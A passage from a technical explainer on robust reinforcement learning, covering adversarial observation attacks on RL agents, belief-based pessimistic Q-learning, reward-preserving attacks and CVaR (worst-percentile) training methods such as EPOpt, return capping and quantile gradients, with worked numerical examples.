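The best policy is to move on from state 1 and stay in states 2 and 3. It earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. The right action is therefore worth 100 in every state, and the wrong one is worth 99 because it loses one reward.

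In this example, the attacker can show the agent any state in place of any other. When the agent is in state 1, the attacker shows it state 2, and the agent stays. When the agent is in state 2 or 3, the attacker shows it state 1, and the agent moves on. Every action is now wrong, so the return drops from 100 to 0.

If retraining stores the true states, the table doesn't change and the agent still earns 0 under attack. In state 1, for example, the agent sees state 2, stays, and receives 0. The target for staying in state 1 is 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, which the table already holds. The same is true of the other wrong actions. If the table had wrongly held 50 for one of these actions, the attacked steps would have corrected it to 99, but the ranking of the actions would not have changed.

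If retraining stores the false observations, an agent that starts in state 1 and sees state 2 will stay and receive 0. The learner then lowers its value for staying in state 2, even though staying there is correct. With a learning rate of 0.1, eleven such steps take that value from 100 to below 99, and the agent begins to move on when it sees state 2. The attacker switches to showing state 3, with the same result. The agent now moves on regardless of what it sees. False observations can no longer hurt it, but it earns a reward only once every three steps, for a return of about 33. Once no attack works, the agent gets truthful observations, relearns to stay in state 2, and becomes vulnerable again.

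Shared observations, where several states look the same to the agent, are a problem in their own right. For example, an attacker might always show state 1. While exploring, the agent spends a third of its time in each state, so staying gives an average reward of 2/3 and moving on gives 1/3. Q-learning therefore settles on staying, which earns 100 from states 2 and 3 and nothing from state 1. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an agent choosing between the two actions with equal probability at every step would earn 50 from any state against any attacker, but a learner that always takes its top-ranked action can't choose at random.

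Zhang and colleagues report that adding attacked states to the replay buffer makes training unstable in most environments, or adds little robustness to strong attacks. The circular chase above would produce this kind of instability, but they did not test whether it was the cause.

Another option is to train the critic on true states but compute its target as if the attacks will continue, so the next action in the target is the one the agent would take on a false observation. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) defines the critic this way. For the fooled agent in the example, moving on from state 1 is then worth 1 instead of 100, because every later action will be wrong.

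*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the corresponding Bellman equation to justify adversarial training for agents that must keep some cost, such as collisions, below a limit. If a policy respects the limit under the attack that causes the highest cost, it respects the limit under every attack with the same budget. This is true almost by definition, so the practical value of the guarantee depends on finding the most harmful attack, and the one-step attack from 2017 generally isn't the most harmful.

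### Separating the training data from the decision rule

In November 2026 Venkatesh and colleagues published an experiment that comes close to testing the true-state version of the 2017 method. They started from belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, which Sun and Zheng introduced in 2024. Its agent keeps a belief M, meaning the set of true states that are consistent with everything it has observed and done. It then takes the action whose worst value over that set is highest:

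a = argmaxₐ min over m in M of Q(m, a)

This worst-case choice can protect an agent without any change to its Q values. Go back to the three states, and suppose the attacker can confuse states 1 and 2 but has to report state 3 truthfully. A greedy agent in state 1 sees state 2, stays, and earns nothing for ever. An agent with the same table and a belief knows that it is in state 1 or state 2. Both actions have a worst-case value of 99, so let it break the tie by moving on. It must now be in state 2 or 3, and since it does not see state 3, it is in state 2. It stays there and its total return is 100. (Had it broken the tie the other way, it would have been stuck too.)

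Sun and Zheng use worst-case reasoning both to choose actions and to compute the training target. To find out which of the two provides the protection, Venkatesh and colleagues built a variant called pessimistic-behaviour, greedy-target Q-learning (PB-GT). It uses the worst-case rule to choose actions while collecting data under attack, but trains on the ordinary target, computed from true states, and acts greedily when tested. They tested both learned Q-functions with both the worst-case and greedy rules, and added standard Q-learning as a baseline.

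The main task was a five-by-five grid with a goal, a bomb and the same rewards as the small map described earlier, including −1 per step. The attacker could report either the agent's true cell or a neighbouring one. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so a return near −1,000 means the agent wandered until time ran out. For each of 500 random seeds, the agent trained normally for 2,000 episodes, then for 500 episodes with one of the two attacked methods.

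For the tests, Venkatesh and colleagues trained 21 attackers by reinforcement learning. In the table, "own attackers" is the average return under the three attackers trained against that combination of Q-function and rule. "Worst case" is the lowest return under any of the 21 attackers or under no attack.

| Training target | Choice at test time | Clean return | Own attackers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
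| Standard Q-learning | greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Ordinary (PB-GT) | greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| Ordinary (PB-GT) | worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |

PB-GT with its greedy rule was hardly better than standard Q-learning. It did better against its own attackers on 59% of seeds and worse on 41%, and in the worst case the two tied on 75% of seeds. The decision rule mattered more, since switching from greedy to worst-case choice improved the worst case on 89.6% of seeds for the pessimistic Q-function and 76.4% for PB-GT's. When both used the worst-case choice, the pessimistic target beat the ordinary one on 65.4% of seeds.

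Even the winner, the full pessimistic method, gets poor results. With no attacker it earns −687, which is worse than its average against its own attackers. Its belief then still contains three or four cells on average, some of them close to the bomb, and the agent is so cautious that about 70% of its episodes run out of time. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that an error of one cell is too large for such a small map.

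In the PB-GT rows, the worst-case choice unexpectedly does slightly worse than the greedy one when each faces attackers trained against it. But the attackers trained against the worst-case choice had an advantage, because they could see the agent's belief. Against attackers that could not see it, PB-GT with the worst-case choice averaged −352 instead of −611.

The second task was that small map itself, a continuous version of the grid five units wide, with a budget of 0.25. Here the worst-case choice cost little when there was no attack, and the pattern is much cleaner. These are the average returns over five seeds under the 32-draw random search:

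| Training target | Worst-case choice | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.8 | −15.4 |
| Ordinary (PB-GT) | 1.9 | −17.0 |

The decision rule accounts for the whole difference. Over ten seeds in the larger comparison, PB-GT with its greedy rule averaged −16.1 and standard Q-learning averaged −20.8, both with standard deviations of about 9.

On the cart-pole, the third task, training on attacked data seems to have hurt performance. PB-GT averaged 418 without an attack, 131 under random noise and 134 under the best of 32 random draws. The standard agents scored 500, 291 and 300, but with so few seeds the size of the gap means little. Venkatesh and colleagues also applied the worst-case choice to the standard agents without changing their weights, and every agent then scored the full 500 under both attacks.

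For this protection to work on the continuous tasks, the agent has to compute its belief from the exact equations of motion and know the attacker's budget. The protection also failed at larger budgets. When the attacker shifted the two pole readings by a constant amount of up to 0.1, twice the usual budget, the average over two seeds fell to 140. Each decision took 1.14 milliseconds, which is 34 times as long as a greedy one but well within the cart-pole's 20-millisecond time step.

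### What follows for the 2017 method

If Pattanaik and colleagues stored true states, their 2017 double DQN method is very similar to PB-GT. Both start from a trained agent, collect data under attack and train towards the ordinary target. In that case, the study gives good reason to doubt that the double DQN method makes agents much more robust to false observations, and the three-state example shows why.

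The two methods visit different states during retraining, though, because the 2017 agent acts greedily on the false observation while PB-GT makes the worst-case choice. Pattanaik and colleagues retrained for as long as they had trained. Venkatesh and colleagues retrained for a much shorter time, and on the cart-pole they adjusted only the last layer of the network. They did not test DDPG or any other method with a separate actor. If the 2017 records held false observations, their study provides little evidence about the effect of training on them, because PB-GT never does so.

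More importantly, the 2017 paper reports its gains under changed physics, whereas Venkatesh and colleagues left the physics unchanged. The two findings are compatible. A fooled agent pushes the cart the wrong way and then has to keep the pole from falling, and a heavier cart would lead it into similar states. Training on these recoveries could improve the agent's actions in those states even if it remained just as easy to fool. This is a plausible explanation of the 2017 gains, but neither paper tests it.

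### How strong the attack should be

Pattanaik and colleagues fixed the attack budget in advance. This is reasonable in image classification, where each image is a separate problem, but in reinforcement learning the effects of an attack compound over an episode. If an attack has a 0.1% chance of making a robot fall at each step, the robot completes a 500-step episode about 61% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it completes about one episode in 150. A modest increase in the budget can therefore make a useful training task almost impossible to complete, and an agent that always fails gets no signal about how to improve. The agent also learns nothing from the attacks if the budget is too small.

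The right attack strength also varies from place to place. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues distinguish two cases for the narrow bridge described in the previous section. If there is a detour that loses little reward, strong attacks near the bridge help by teaching the agent to take the detour. If the agent has to cross, attacks on the bridge must be weak enough for it to get across.

Their answer, from January 2026, is the reward-preserving attack, which limits the damage instead of the size of the perturbation. Take a state and an action, and let Q_clean be the best achievable value without an attack and Q_worst the best achievable value under the most harmful attack within the budget. An attack is permitted if an agent that has adapted to it can still achieve at least

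Q_worst + ρ (Q_clean − Q_worst)

where ρ is a fraction chosen in advance. With ρ = 1 the attack may do no damage, and with ρ = 0 anything within the budget is allowed. Here is an invented example with ρ = 0.6:

| Size of perturbation | Best value on open ground | Best value on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 85 |
| 0.10 | 99 | 60 |
| 0.20 | 97 | 30 |
| 0.30 | 90 | 20 |

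On open ground the agent must be able to achieve 90 + 0.6 × 10 = 96, so the attacker can go up to 0.20. On the bridge the threshold is 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68, and the attacker has to stop at 0.05. Because the rule preserves a share of the gap rather than a fixed number of points, it forbids a perturbation that lowers what the agent can achieve by 10 points on open ground but allows one that lowers it by 15 on the bridge.

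ρ also determines when the agent should prefer a safer route. Apart from a small correction, it should switch when the gain in the worst case exceeds ρ/(1 − ρ) times the loss in the normal case. With ρ = 0.6 that factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 points in the normal case is worth taking if it improves the worst case by more than 15. But if the full budget is so large that the worst attack removes all reward everywhere, every state has the same worst case, so no detour can improve it. The best route is then the same as without attacks, and the agent learns only to recover from mistakes along the way.

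Nobody can compute these best values for a real robot, so Schott and colleagues approximate them. They use a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the adapted one, and add a critic that predicts the return with the size of the perturbation as an input. At each step the attacker checks 40 sizes and takes the largest that meets the condition as a limit. It then draws the actual size from an exponential distribution with a 1% chance of exceeding that limit, so the average attack is only about a fifth as large as the limit.

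Their records contain the true state and the direction and size of the perturbation, which is enough to reconstruct the false observation. The agent's own critic learns from true states, while its actor acts on false observations. This avoids the dilemma in the three-state example, because the critic evaluates each action in the state where it happened and the actor can still learn how to respond to a false observation. Double DQN has no separate actor, so it cannot separate the two in this way.

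Schott and colleagues tested the method on the half-cheetah. They started with an agent trained for 20 million steps without attacks, using soft actor-critic, a relative of DDPG that randomises its actions. They then trained it for 30 million more steps under attack, with an l2 budget of 0.3 for setting the limit and occasional attacks of up to 0.5. Agents with ρ between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well at every attack size tested, and ρ = 0.6 was best.

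Agents trained at one fixed attack size did well at that size but noticeably worse at much smaller or larger ones, so the 2017 results from training with fixed budgets may not hold at other sizes. Drawing the size uniformly at random during training made agents more broadly robust. The reward-preserving agent still outperformed these agents at every attack size in the main comparison and had a higher clean return. Under two other kinds of attack, agents trained at one size sometimes did slightly better than the reward-preserving agent at that size, but did worse under stronger attacks or none.

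The evidence comes from one robot and three training runs per setting, and Schott and colleagues tuned ρ and the two budgets on the same kind of tests they report. They left attacks on the physics for later work. Even so, their agents became harder to fool, unlike PB-GT's. One of the many differences between the methods is that Schott and colleagues train the actor on the false observations themselves.

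## The worst-percentile return objective

Adversarial training changes the experience that an agent learns from, but the agent still tries to maximise its average return. An average can hide rare disasters. Suppose ten episodes under one policy end with these returns:

100, 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 80, 75, 20, 5

The policy's mean return is 72. A steadier policy that returns 65 in every episode has a lower mean, so training to maximize mean return favors the first policy, even though many people would accept a mean return 7 points lower to avoid the episodes that return 20 and 5. The steadier policy can score higher when the objective is the worst-percentile return.

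### The quantile and the average below it

The α-quantile of the returns, q_α, is the lowest return such that at least a fraction α of the outcomes are at or below it. In the example, q_α is 20 when α = 0.2, because two of the ten returns are 20 or less. In finance, it is called value at risk (VaR).

The worst-percentile return at level α, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. If α = 0.2 and the worst fifth of returns are 5 and 20, the CVaR is their average, 12.5. For the steady policy, the quantile and the CVaR are both 65.

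The quantile marks where the bad tail begins, but it doesn't depend on how low the returns in that tail are. If the worst episode had returned −500 instead of 5, the 0.2-quantile would still be 20, but the CVaR would drop to −240. Maximising a quantile therefore gives no protection against the worst outcomes.

The choice of α decides which policy wins:

| α | CVaR of the varied policy | CVaR of the steady policy |
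|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 65 |
| 0.8 | 65.6 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 65 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 65 |
| 0.1 or less | 5 | 65 |

At α = 1, the worst fraction includes every outcome, so CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible outcome. An estimate from ten episodes cannot be lower than the worst of the ten, even if worse outcomes are possible. The two policies have equal CVaR at α = 0.78, and the steady one has the higher CVaR at every lower α.

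When αN is not a whole number, the definition needs more care. The general formula is

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_β dβ

which is the average of all the quantiles from level 0 up to α. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter of ten episodes is two and a half episodes, so the formula counts the third-worst return at half weight and gives (5 + 20 + 37.5)/2.5 = 25. Averaging every return at or below the 0.25-quantile, which is 75, would give 33.3.

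CVaR is harder to maximise than a mean. An equivalent formula, where R is the return, is

CVaR_α = max over y of { y − (1/α) × expected value of max(y − R, 0) }

and the best y is the α-quantile. For a fixed y, all that matters is how far an episode falls short of y. An agent that has already earned more than y can gamble with nothing to lose as long as it can't drop back below y, while an agent in the same state that has earned less may need to play safe. The best action can therefore depend on the rewards collected so far as well as on the current state. The ordinary Bellman equation has no place for this, and maximising CVaR separately at each step does not maximise the CVaR of the whole return. Most methods work with whole episodes instead.

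### Estimating the gradient from samples

Policy-gradient methods run a batch of episodes, then adjust the policy's weights θ to make the actions taken in better episodes more likely. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2015) derived a version for the worst-percentile return.

A small change in θ has two effects on CVaR. It changes how likely each return in the tail is, and it moves the quantile at which the tail ends. The quantile's own derivative would be awkward to estimate, but the tail must always contain exactly a fraction α of the outcomes, and this constraint ties the two effects together. Tamar and colleagues used it to eliminate the derivative. For N sampled episodes the result is

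gradient ≈ (1/αN) Σ (Rᵢ − q̂) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The outer sum runs over the episodes whose return Rᵢ is at or below the sample quantile q̂. The inner sum runs over the steps of episode i, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The formula needs no model of the environment, because only the policy's probabilities depend on θ.

The weight Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive for the episodes used in the update, so each one with a nonzero weight makes its own actions less likely. In the example with α = 0.2, the episode that returned 5 gets a weight of −15, the episode that returned 20 gets a weight of zero, and the other eight are not used.

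Subtracting q̂ is essential. An ordinary policy gradient also subtracts a number from each return, called a baseline, to reduce noise, but any constant works there because it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Within the tail, the constant does affect the average gradient, because a change in θ can move probability into or out of the tail. With no baseline, the two bad episodes in the example would get weights of +5 and +20, and the update would make both more likely.

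Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the error has no limit. Let the return follow a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and let α = 0.5. Raising θ by 1 raises every return by 1, so the true gradient is 1. Without the baseline, the estimate averages 1 − 0.8θ. At θ = 10 this is about −7, and the learner would make its returns worse. (The paper's appendix has a plus sign where the minus belongs, which puts the failure at negative θ.)

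Even the correct formula is slightly biased, because q̂ is estimated from the same sample, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues proved that the method converges to a local optimum under smoothness conditions. They tested it on Tetris with α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update. Clearing four lines at once scored 16 points, against 1 point for a single line, so leaving a deep gap and waiting for the right piece raised the average score. The agent trained on CVaR learned to avoid such gaps. Its average score was lower than an ordinary agent's, but it scored higher in its worst 5% of games.

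### The EPOpt algorithm

In Tetris the risk comes from the order of the pieces. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, applied the same objective to uncertainty about physics. A robot trained in a simulator may later meet a different mass or friction, so they trained it on an ensemble, meaning a whole range of simulated models. (The paper's symbol for the worst fraction is ε. It is the same quantity as α.)

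For the hopper, they varied four properties: the mass of the torso, the friction of the ground, and the damping and inertia of the joints. The mass, for example, had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, with limits at 3 and 9. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw 240 sets of physical properties, which gives 240 simulated models.
2. Run the current policy for one episode of up to 1,000 steps in each model. The policy receives no information about which model it is in.
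3. Compute the α-quantile of the 240 returns.
4. Keep the episodes at or below the quantile. At α = 0.1 there are 24.
5. Update the policy on those episodes alone, using TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one update.

Training on only the worst episodes from the beginning made learning unstable. An untrained robot needs good episodes to learn how to hop well, but step 4 removes them. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore set α = 1 for the first 100 rounds and switched to the desired value for the last 100.

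They also needed a baseline, because performance dropped very quickly when they removed it at the switch to α = 0.1. Their baseline is a linear estimate of the return still to come, fitted to the kept episodes, so it lies near the average of the tail rather than at the quantile used in Tamar's formula. In the ten-episode example, a baseline equal to that average gives weights of −7.5 and +7.5 instead of −15 and 0, which makes the actions behind a return of 20 more likely. In the normal-distribution example, the same choice gives an average gradient of 0.36 instead of 1, so the direction is right but the size is too small. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that methods of this kind often accept more bias to reduce noise, and so may lose the convergence guarantee.

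### Bad physics and bad luck

The EPOpt paper's formula and algorithm optimise different things. The formula ranks the models by the policy's expected return on each, then averages over the worst fraction. The algorithm runs one episode per model and ranks the episodes by return. The return from a single episode depends on chance as well as the physics, through factors such as the starting position and the randomness in the policy's actions.

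The formula and the algorithm can select entirely different models, as an invented example shows. Suppose 24 of 240 models have a heavy torso and always return 1,500. The other 216 have a light torso and return 3,000, except in the one episode in nine that ends in an early fall and returns 300. The light models average 2,700, so the formula at α = 0.1 selects the 24 heavy ones. In a batch with the average number of falls, 24, the algorithm selects only those falls and doesn't train on the heavy torso.

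Both ranking episodes and ranking models are valid. Ranking episodes gives the CVaR of the return as defined above, which includes every source of randomness. Ranking models gives an agent that copes with unfavourable physics on average but may still have unlucky episodes. It also needs many more simulations, because estimating a model's expected return takes several episodes. Ten episodes per model would mean 2,400 per update. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) takes the second approach, applying CVaR to a policy's expected cost across sampled models.

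For the hopper, both rankings pick much the same episodes if nearly all the variation in returns comes from the physics rather than from chance. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that, at a given mass and friction, the α = 0.1 policy's 10th-percentile return nearly equalled its average return, so chance seems to have added little variation for that policy. It may have added more earlier in training, when the robot falls more often.

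### What the ensemble and the percentile each contribute

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained hoppers at eight values of α and tested them on a grid of physical properties. They also trained another hopper on a single model with every property at its mean. The percentiles below are of the returns in these tests.

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
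| One fixed model | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| Ensemble, α = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.3 | 3,121 | 1,461 | 1,635 | 3,251 | 3,395 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

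Training on an ensemble of models with α = 1 raises the mean return by 1,514. Lowering α to 0.1 then reduces the mean by 161, or 5%, so the whole gain in the mean comes from the ensemble. The 10th percentile rises by 940 with the ensemble and by another 1,494 with the lower α, so the percentile objective improves it more than the ensemble does.

That last number overstates the benefit of the percentile objective, though. At α = 0.1, the return jumps from 1,618 at the 5th percentile to 2,848 at the 10th. Rajeswaran and colleagues say a return above 2,500 roughly means that the robot hopped to the end of the episode without falling. By that measure, the α = 0.1 robot fell in somewhere between 5% and 10% of the tests, and the 10th percentile happens to lie just above the returns from those tests. At the 5th percentile, the ensemble adds 846 to the return and the lower α adds only 420.

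Fall rates give a steadier comparison. The robot trained on one model fell in more than half of the tests, and the robot trained on the ensemble with α = 1 fell in more than a quarter. Reducing the fall rate to less than a tenth is well worth losing 5% of the mean return.

Lowering α does not help at every step. At α = 0.5, the 5th and 10th percentiles are worse than at α = 1. At α = 0.05, the mean and the 10th percentile are lower than at α = 0.1, and the 5th percentile is only 44 higher. The table includes no measure of variation between training runs, so some of these differences may be noise. It also has no robot trained on one fixed model with α below 1, so it can't show what the percentile objective would do without the ensemble.

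Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, found a similar compromise for options, which are reusable behaviours that an agent can string together. When the physics was uncertain, options trained on CVaR did better in the worst case than those trained on the average, and better on average than those trained on the worst case.

### Waste, flat tails and blindness to success

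At α = 0.1, EPOpt updates on 24 of its 240 episodes and uses the other 216 only to locate the quantile. At α = 0.05, it updates on 12. According to Greenberg and colleagues, sample efficiency is lower than in ordinary training by a factor of 1/α, so a learner at α = 0.01 needs about a hundred times as many episodes to get the same number of useful ones.

The gradient can also be zero. If the three worst returns in the ten-episode example were all 5, the 0.2-quantile would be 5, and all three kept episodes would have a weight of zero. This is common in tasks where failure always earns the same return, especially early in training, when the agent mostly fails.

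Greenberg and colleagues studied the problem in a maze where a short path and a long path lead to a goal worth 16 points. The agent loses one point per step, up to 32 points. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path imposes a further penalty that averages 32 points. The expected penalty is therefore 6.4 points, and the short path has the higher mean return. At α = 0.05, the long path is better because the penalty averages about 76 points in the worst 5% of trips down the short path.

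The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient never learned this. In some batches it took the long path in up to half of the episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so they weren't used for learning. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". In most rounds, the agent had wandered about in all the worst episodes without meeting the guard or reaching the goal. Those episodes all had the same return of −32, so the gradient was zero.

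Running more episodes per update makes the escape even less likely. Suppose a fraction β of the episodes share the lowest return, with β greater than α. The learner gets a signal only if the sample happens to contain so few of these failures that the sample quantile rises above them. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the chance of this happening at any point in n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

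With 400 episodes per update, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of a lucky error is below one in ten million even over a million updates. A larger N reduces this chance by making the quantile more accurate.

Starting at α = 1, as EPOpt does, lets the agent see successful episodes, but it can still learn the wrong behavior. When Greenberg and colleagues gradually lowered α from 1, their maze agent learned the short path, which was the wrong one for the worst-percentile objective, and stayed with it. An agent first trained on the mean return did the same.

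### Making bad conditions more common

Importance sampling can reduce this waste by simulating bad conditions more often than they really occur and giving each such episode a smaller weight to correct for it. Tamar and colleagues tried it in Tetris at α = 0.01 with 200 games per update, where the plain method has only two games in its tail, and training converged more than twice as fast.

Greenberg and colleagues combined a sampler with a gradual reduction of α. The sampler learns which conditions produce low returns and draws them more often, but a fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution in case the dangerous conditions change as the agent improves. In the maze, the sampler makes the guard more frequent and the toll higher. While α is still large, the agent can learn from good routes, and it evaluates them under these bad conditions. It learned the long path. Neither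 method was enough by itself. With the sampler alone, the agent still overlooked the good routes.

Another experiment used a driving task in which the agent follows an erratic car as closely as it safely can. The car in front brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. At α = 0.01, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines and had none of the ordinary agent's rare collisions. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than the ordinary agent even on CVaR, which it was meant to improve.

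The method requires the trainer to control the training conditions. In EPOpt's setting, the trainer already chooses the mass and friction, but the method cannot be used for tasks whose randomness the trainer cannot control.

### Keeping all the episodes

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode and limits the high returns instead. The learner maximises the average of min(R, C), where R is an episode's return and C is a cap. The paper proves that if C equals the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns, any policy that maximises the capped average also maximises CVaR.

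If the two policies from the start of this section are the only choices and α = 0.2, the steady policy is better, with a quantile of 65. With a cap of 65, the varied policy's eight good returns count as 65 each, so its capped average is 54.5 and the steady policy wins. With no cap, the varied policy would win by 72 to 65. With a cap of 5, the two would tie, leaving nothing to learn.

Nobody knows the right cap in advance. Mead and colleagues move it gradually towards the current policy's quantile and never let it drop below a chosen minimum. In a harder version of the maze, where the penalty for each step continues past 32, they trained six agents with each method at α = 0.05:

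| Method | Long path | Short path | Never reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO on the worst episodes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a grid version of the maze, PPO on the worst episodes also found the long path every time, but return capping needed only about half as many steps. The results in both mazes depended heavily on the minimum cap. A high minimum, even the theoretically correct one, led agents to take the short path, probably because it is easier to find. In a spacecraft-landing task, the minimum that worked came from an agent trained to maximize mean return, which required another 400,000 training steps.

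Another approach uses an ordinary policy wherever caution is unnecessary. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds the agent from two policies and a learned weight that decides how often to follow each one in each state. One policy learns from all the stored episodes to maximise the mean return. The CVaR gradient trains the other policy and the weight. In the paper's maze, the agent needs caution only near the start, where it chooses its route. The approach is weaker when caution and average return conflict in many states. Mead and colleagues found that the mixture settled on the ordinary policy in their modified spacecraft task.

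CVaR can also serve as a constraint. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) maximises a walking robot's mean return while keeping its CVaR within a limit, so good episodes still contribute to the objective. Its training rule builds on PPO because direct gradient estimates from sampled episodes were too noisy. This differs from maximising CVaR because training gives the worst episodes no extra weight once the agent meets the limit.

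### Quantile gradients

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, January 2026) uses the definition of CVaR as the average of the quantiles below α. Unlike CVaR, quantiles satisfy a kind of Bellman equation, so a learner can estimate them from single steps, including the steps of good episodes.

Their method trains a network that estimates, for every state, the quantiles of the return still to come. In each episode:

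1. Draw a level β at random between 0 and α, and take the β-quantile at the starting state as a threshold.
2. After each step, subtract the reward from the threshold and divide by the discount factor γ. This gives the return that the agent still needs.
3. Find the level at which the new state's quantile reaches this amount, and use it as the new β.
4. Score each action by β minus the estimated probability of missing the threshold after taking it.

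Suppose β is 0.1 and the threshold is 20. An action that misses the threshold 4% of the time scores +0.06, and one that misses it 25% of the time scores −0.15. If the agent then earns 5 points, it still needs 15 (ignoring the discount). If 30% of the outcomes from the new state fall below 15, β becomes 0.3. The method therefore keeps track of the rewards so far during training, although the finished policy depends only on the current state.

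Luo and Delage add this gradient to the standard one:

(1 − ω) × CVaR gradient + ω × average quantile gradient

where ω is between 0 and 1. The two terms are estimates for the same objective, so in principle the mixture changes only how fast the agent learns.

They compared the method with the standard CVaR gradient, return capping and other remedies on three tasks, with ten training runs each. Each update collected 20 episodes, of which the standard gradient used only two in the maze (α = 0.1) and four in the other tasks (α = 0.2). In the maze, the standard gradient failed. Return capping achieved high returns there but did not find the long path in every run, while the new method settled on that path quickly.

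In the spacecraft task, landing on the right added random noise to the reward with a standard deviation of 100. Only the new method learned to land on the left nearly 100% of the time, and it had the highest CVaR. In the third task, balancing a pole on a cart, rewards were noisy whenever the cart moved more than 0.01 to the right of the centre. The standard gradient learned to avoid the noise, but slowly. Return capping earned high returns but didn't consistently avoid the noise, while the new method earned high returns and avoided the noise consistently.

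These results make quantile gradients the most promising of the remedies, but the tests favored them in some ways. The noise in the spacecraft and pole tasks averages zero, so an agent can avoid it without giving up expected reward. Mead and colleagues had added a 70-point bonus for landing on the noisy side to make agents choose between expected reward and avoiding noise. Return capping may also have been at a disadvantage in the maze, where Luo and Delage appear to have used the theoretically correct cap, which worked badly in Mead's mazes.

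There is no proof yet that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point. Luo and Delage suggest reducing ω to zero during training, so that training ends with the standard gradient and its guarantees. In all three tasks, the agents were trained and tested in the same environment, so the results concern randomness the agents had already encountered. EPOpt's ensemble, by contrast, was meant to prepare a robot for physics that its designers could not know.

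## How the percentile objective differs from worst-case robust control

The max-min objective does not use the probability of each model in its set, whereas computing the worst-percentile return requires a probability for every outcome and a choice of α.

Suppose a cart is either light or heavy. A bold policy has an expected return of 100 on the light cart and 10 on the heavy one, and a cautious policy has 50 and 40. Max-min always picks the cautious policy, because its worst case is 40 instead of 10. The worst-percentile objective, ranking carts by expected return as in EPOpt's formula, picks differently depending on how common heavy carts are. At α = 0.1:

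| Chance of a heavy cart | CVaR of the bold policy | CVaR of the cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 49 |
| 5% | 55 | 45 |
| 8% | 28 | 42 |
| 10% or more | 10 | 40 |

The preferred policy changes at 6.25%. Under max-min, the choice depends only on whether the designer includes the heavy cart in the set. If the designer leaves it out, the bold policy wins 100 to 50.

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warns that the max-min approach can be too conservative, because it may give up performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely one. The approach usually compares expected returns, so it also ignores bad luck within each model. That suits a policy that will run many times, because good and bad luck average out. The percentile objective, however, depends on accurate probabilities. A designer who believes that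 1% of carts are heavy will choose the bold policy, and will regret it if the true figure is 20%.

### CVaR as a game against a limited adversary

The two objectives are closer than they look. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that CVaR is itself a kind of worst case. Their adversary multiplies the environment's transition probabilities by factors of its choice. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. The adversary also has a trajectory budget, which limits its total interference over an episode: along any possible sequence of states, the product of its factors can be at most 1/α. For a fixed policy, the lowest expected return that this adversary can force is exactly the CVaR at level α. (Chow and colleagues write the result for costs, so they have a highest expected cost instead.)

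An informal proof takes five steps:

1. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities. The adversary's factors therefore multiply it by a single weight W, which is the product of the factors.
2. W is never negative and never exceeds 1/α. Its average under the original probabilities is 1, because the new probabilities add up to 1.
3. To push the expected return as low as possible, the adversary gives the worst trajectories the full weight 1/α until they hold all the probability. These are the trajectories that originally had a total probability of α. All the others get a weight of zero, except that one on the boundary may get something in between.
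4. The expected return is now the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, which is the CVaR.
5. The adversary can produce these weights one transition at a time. For each transition, its factor is the average W of the trajectories still possible afterwards, divided by the average W of those possible before. When the factors are multiplied, everything cancels except W.

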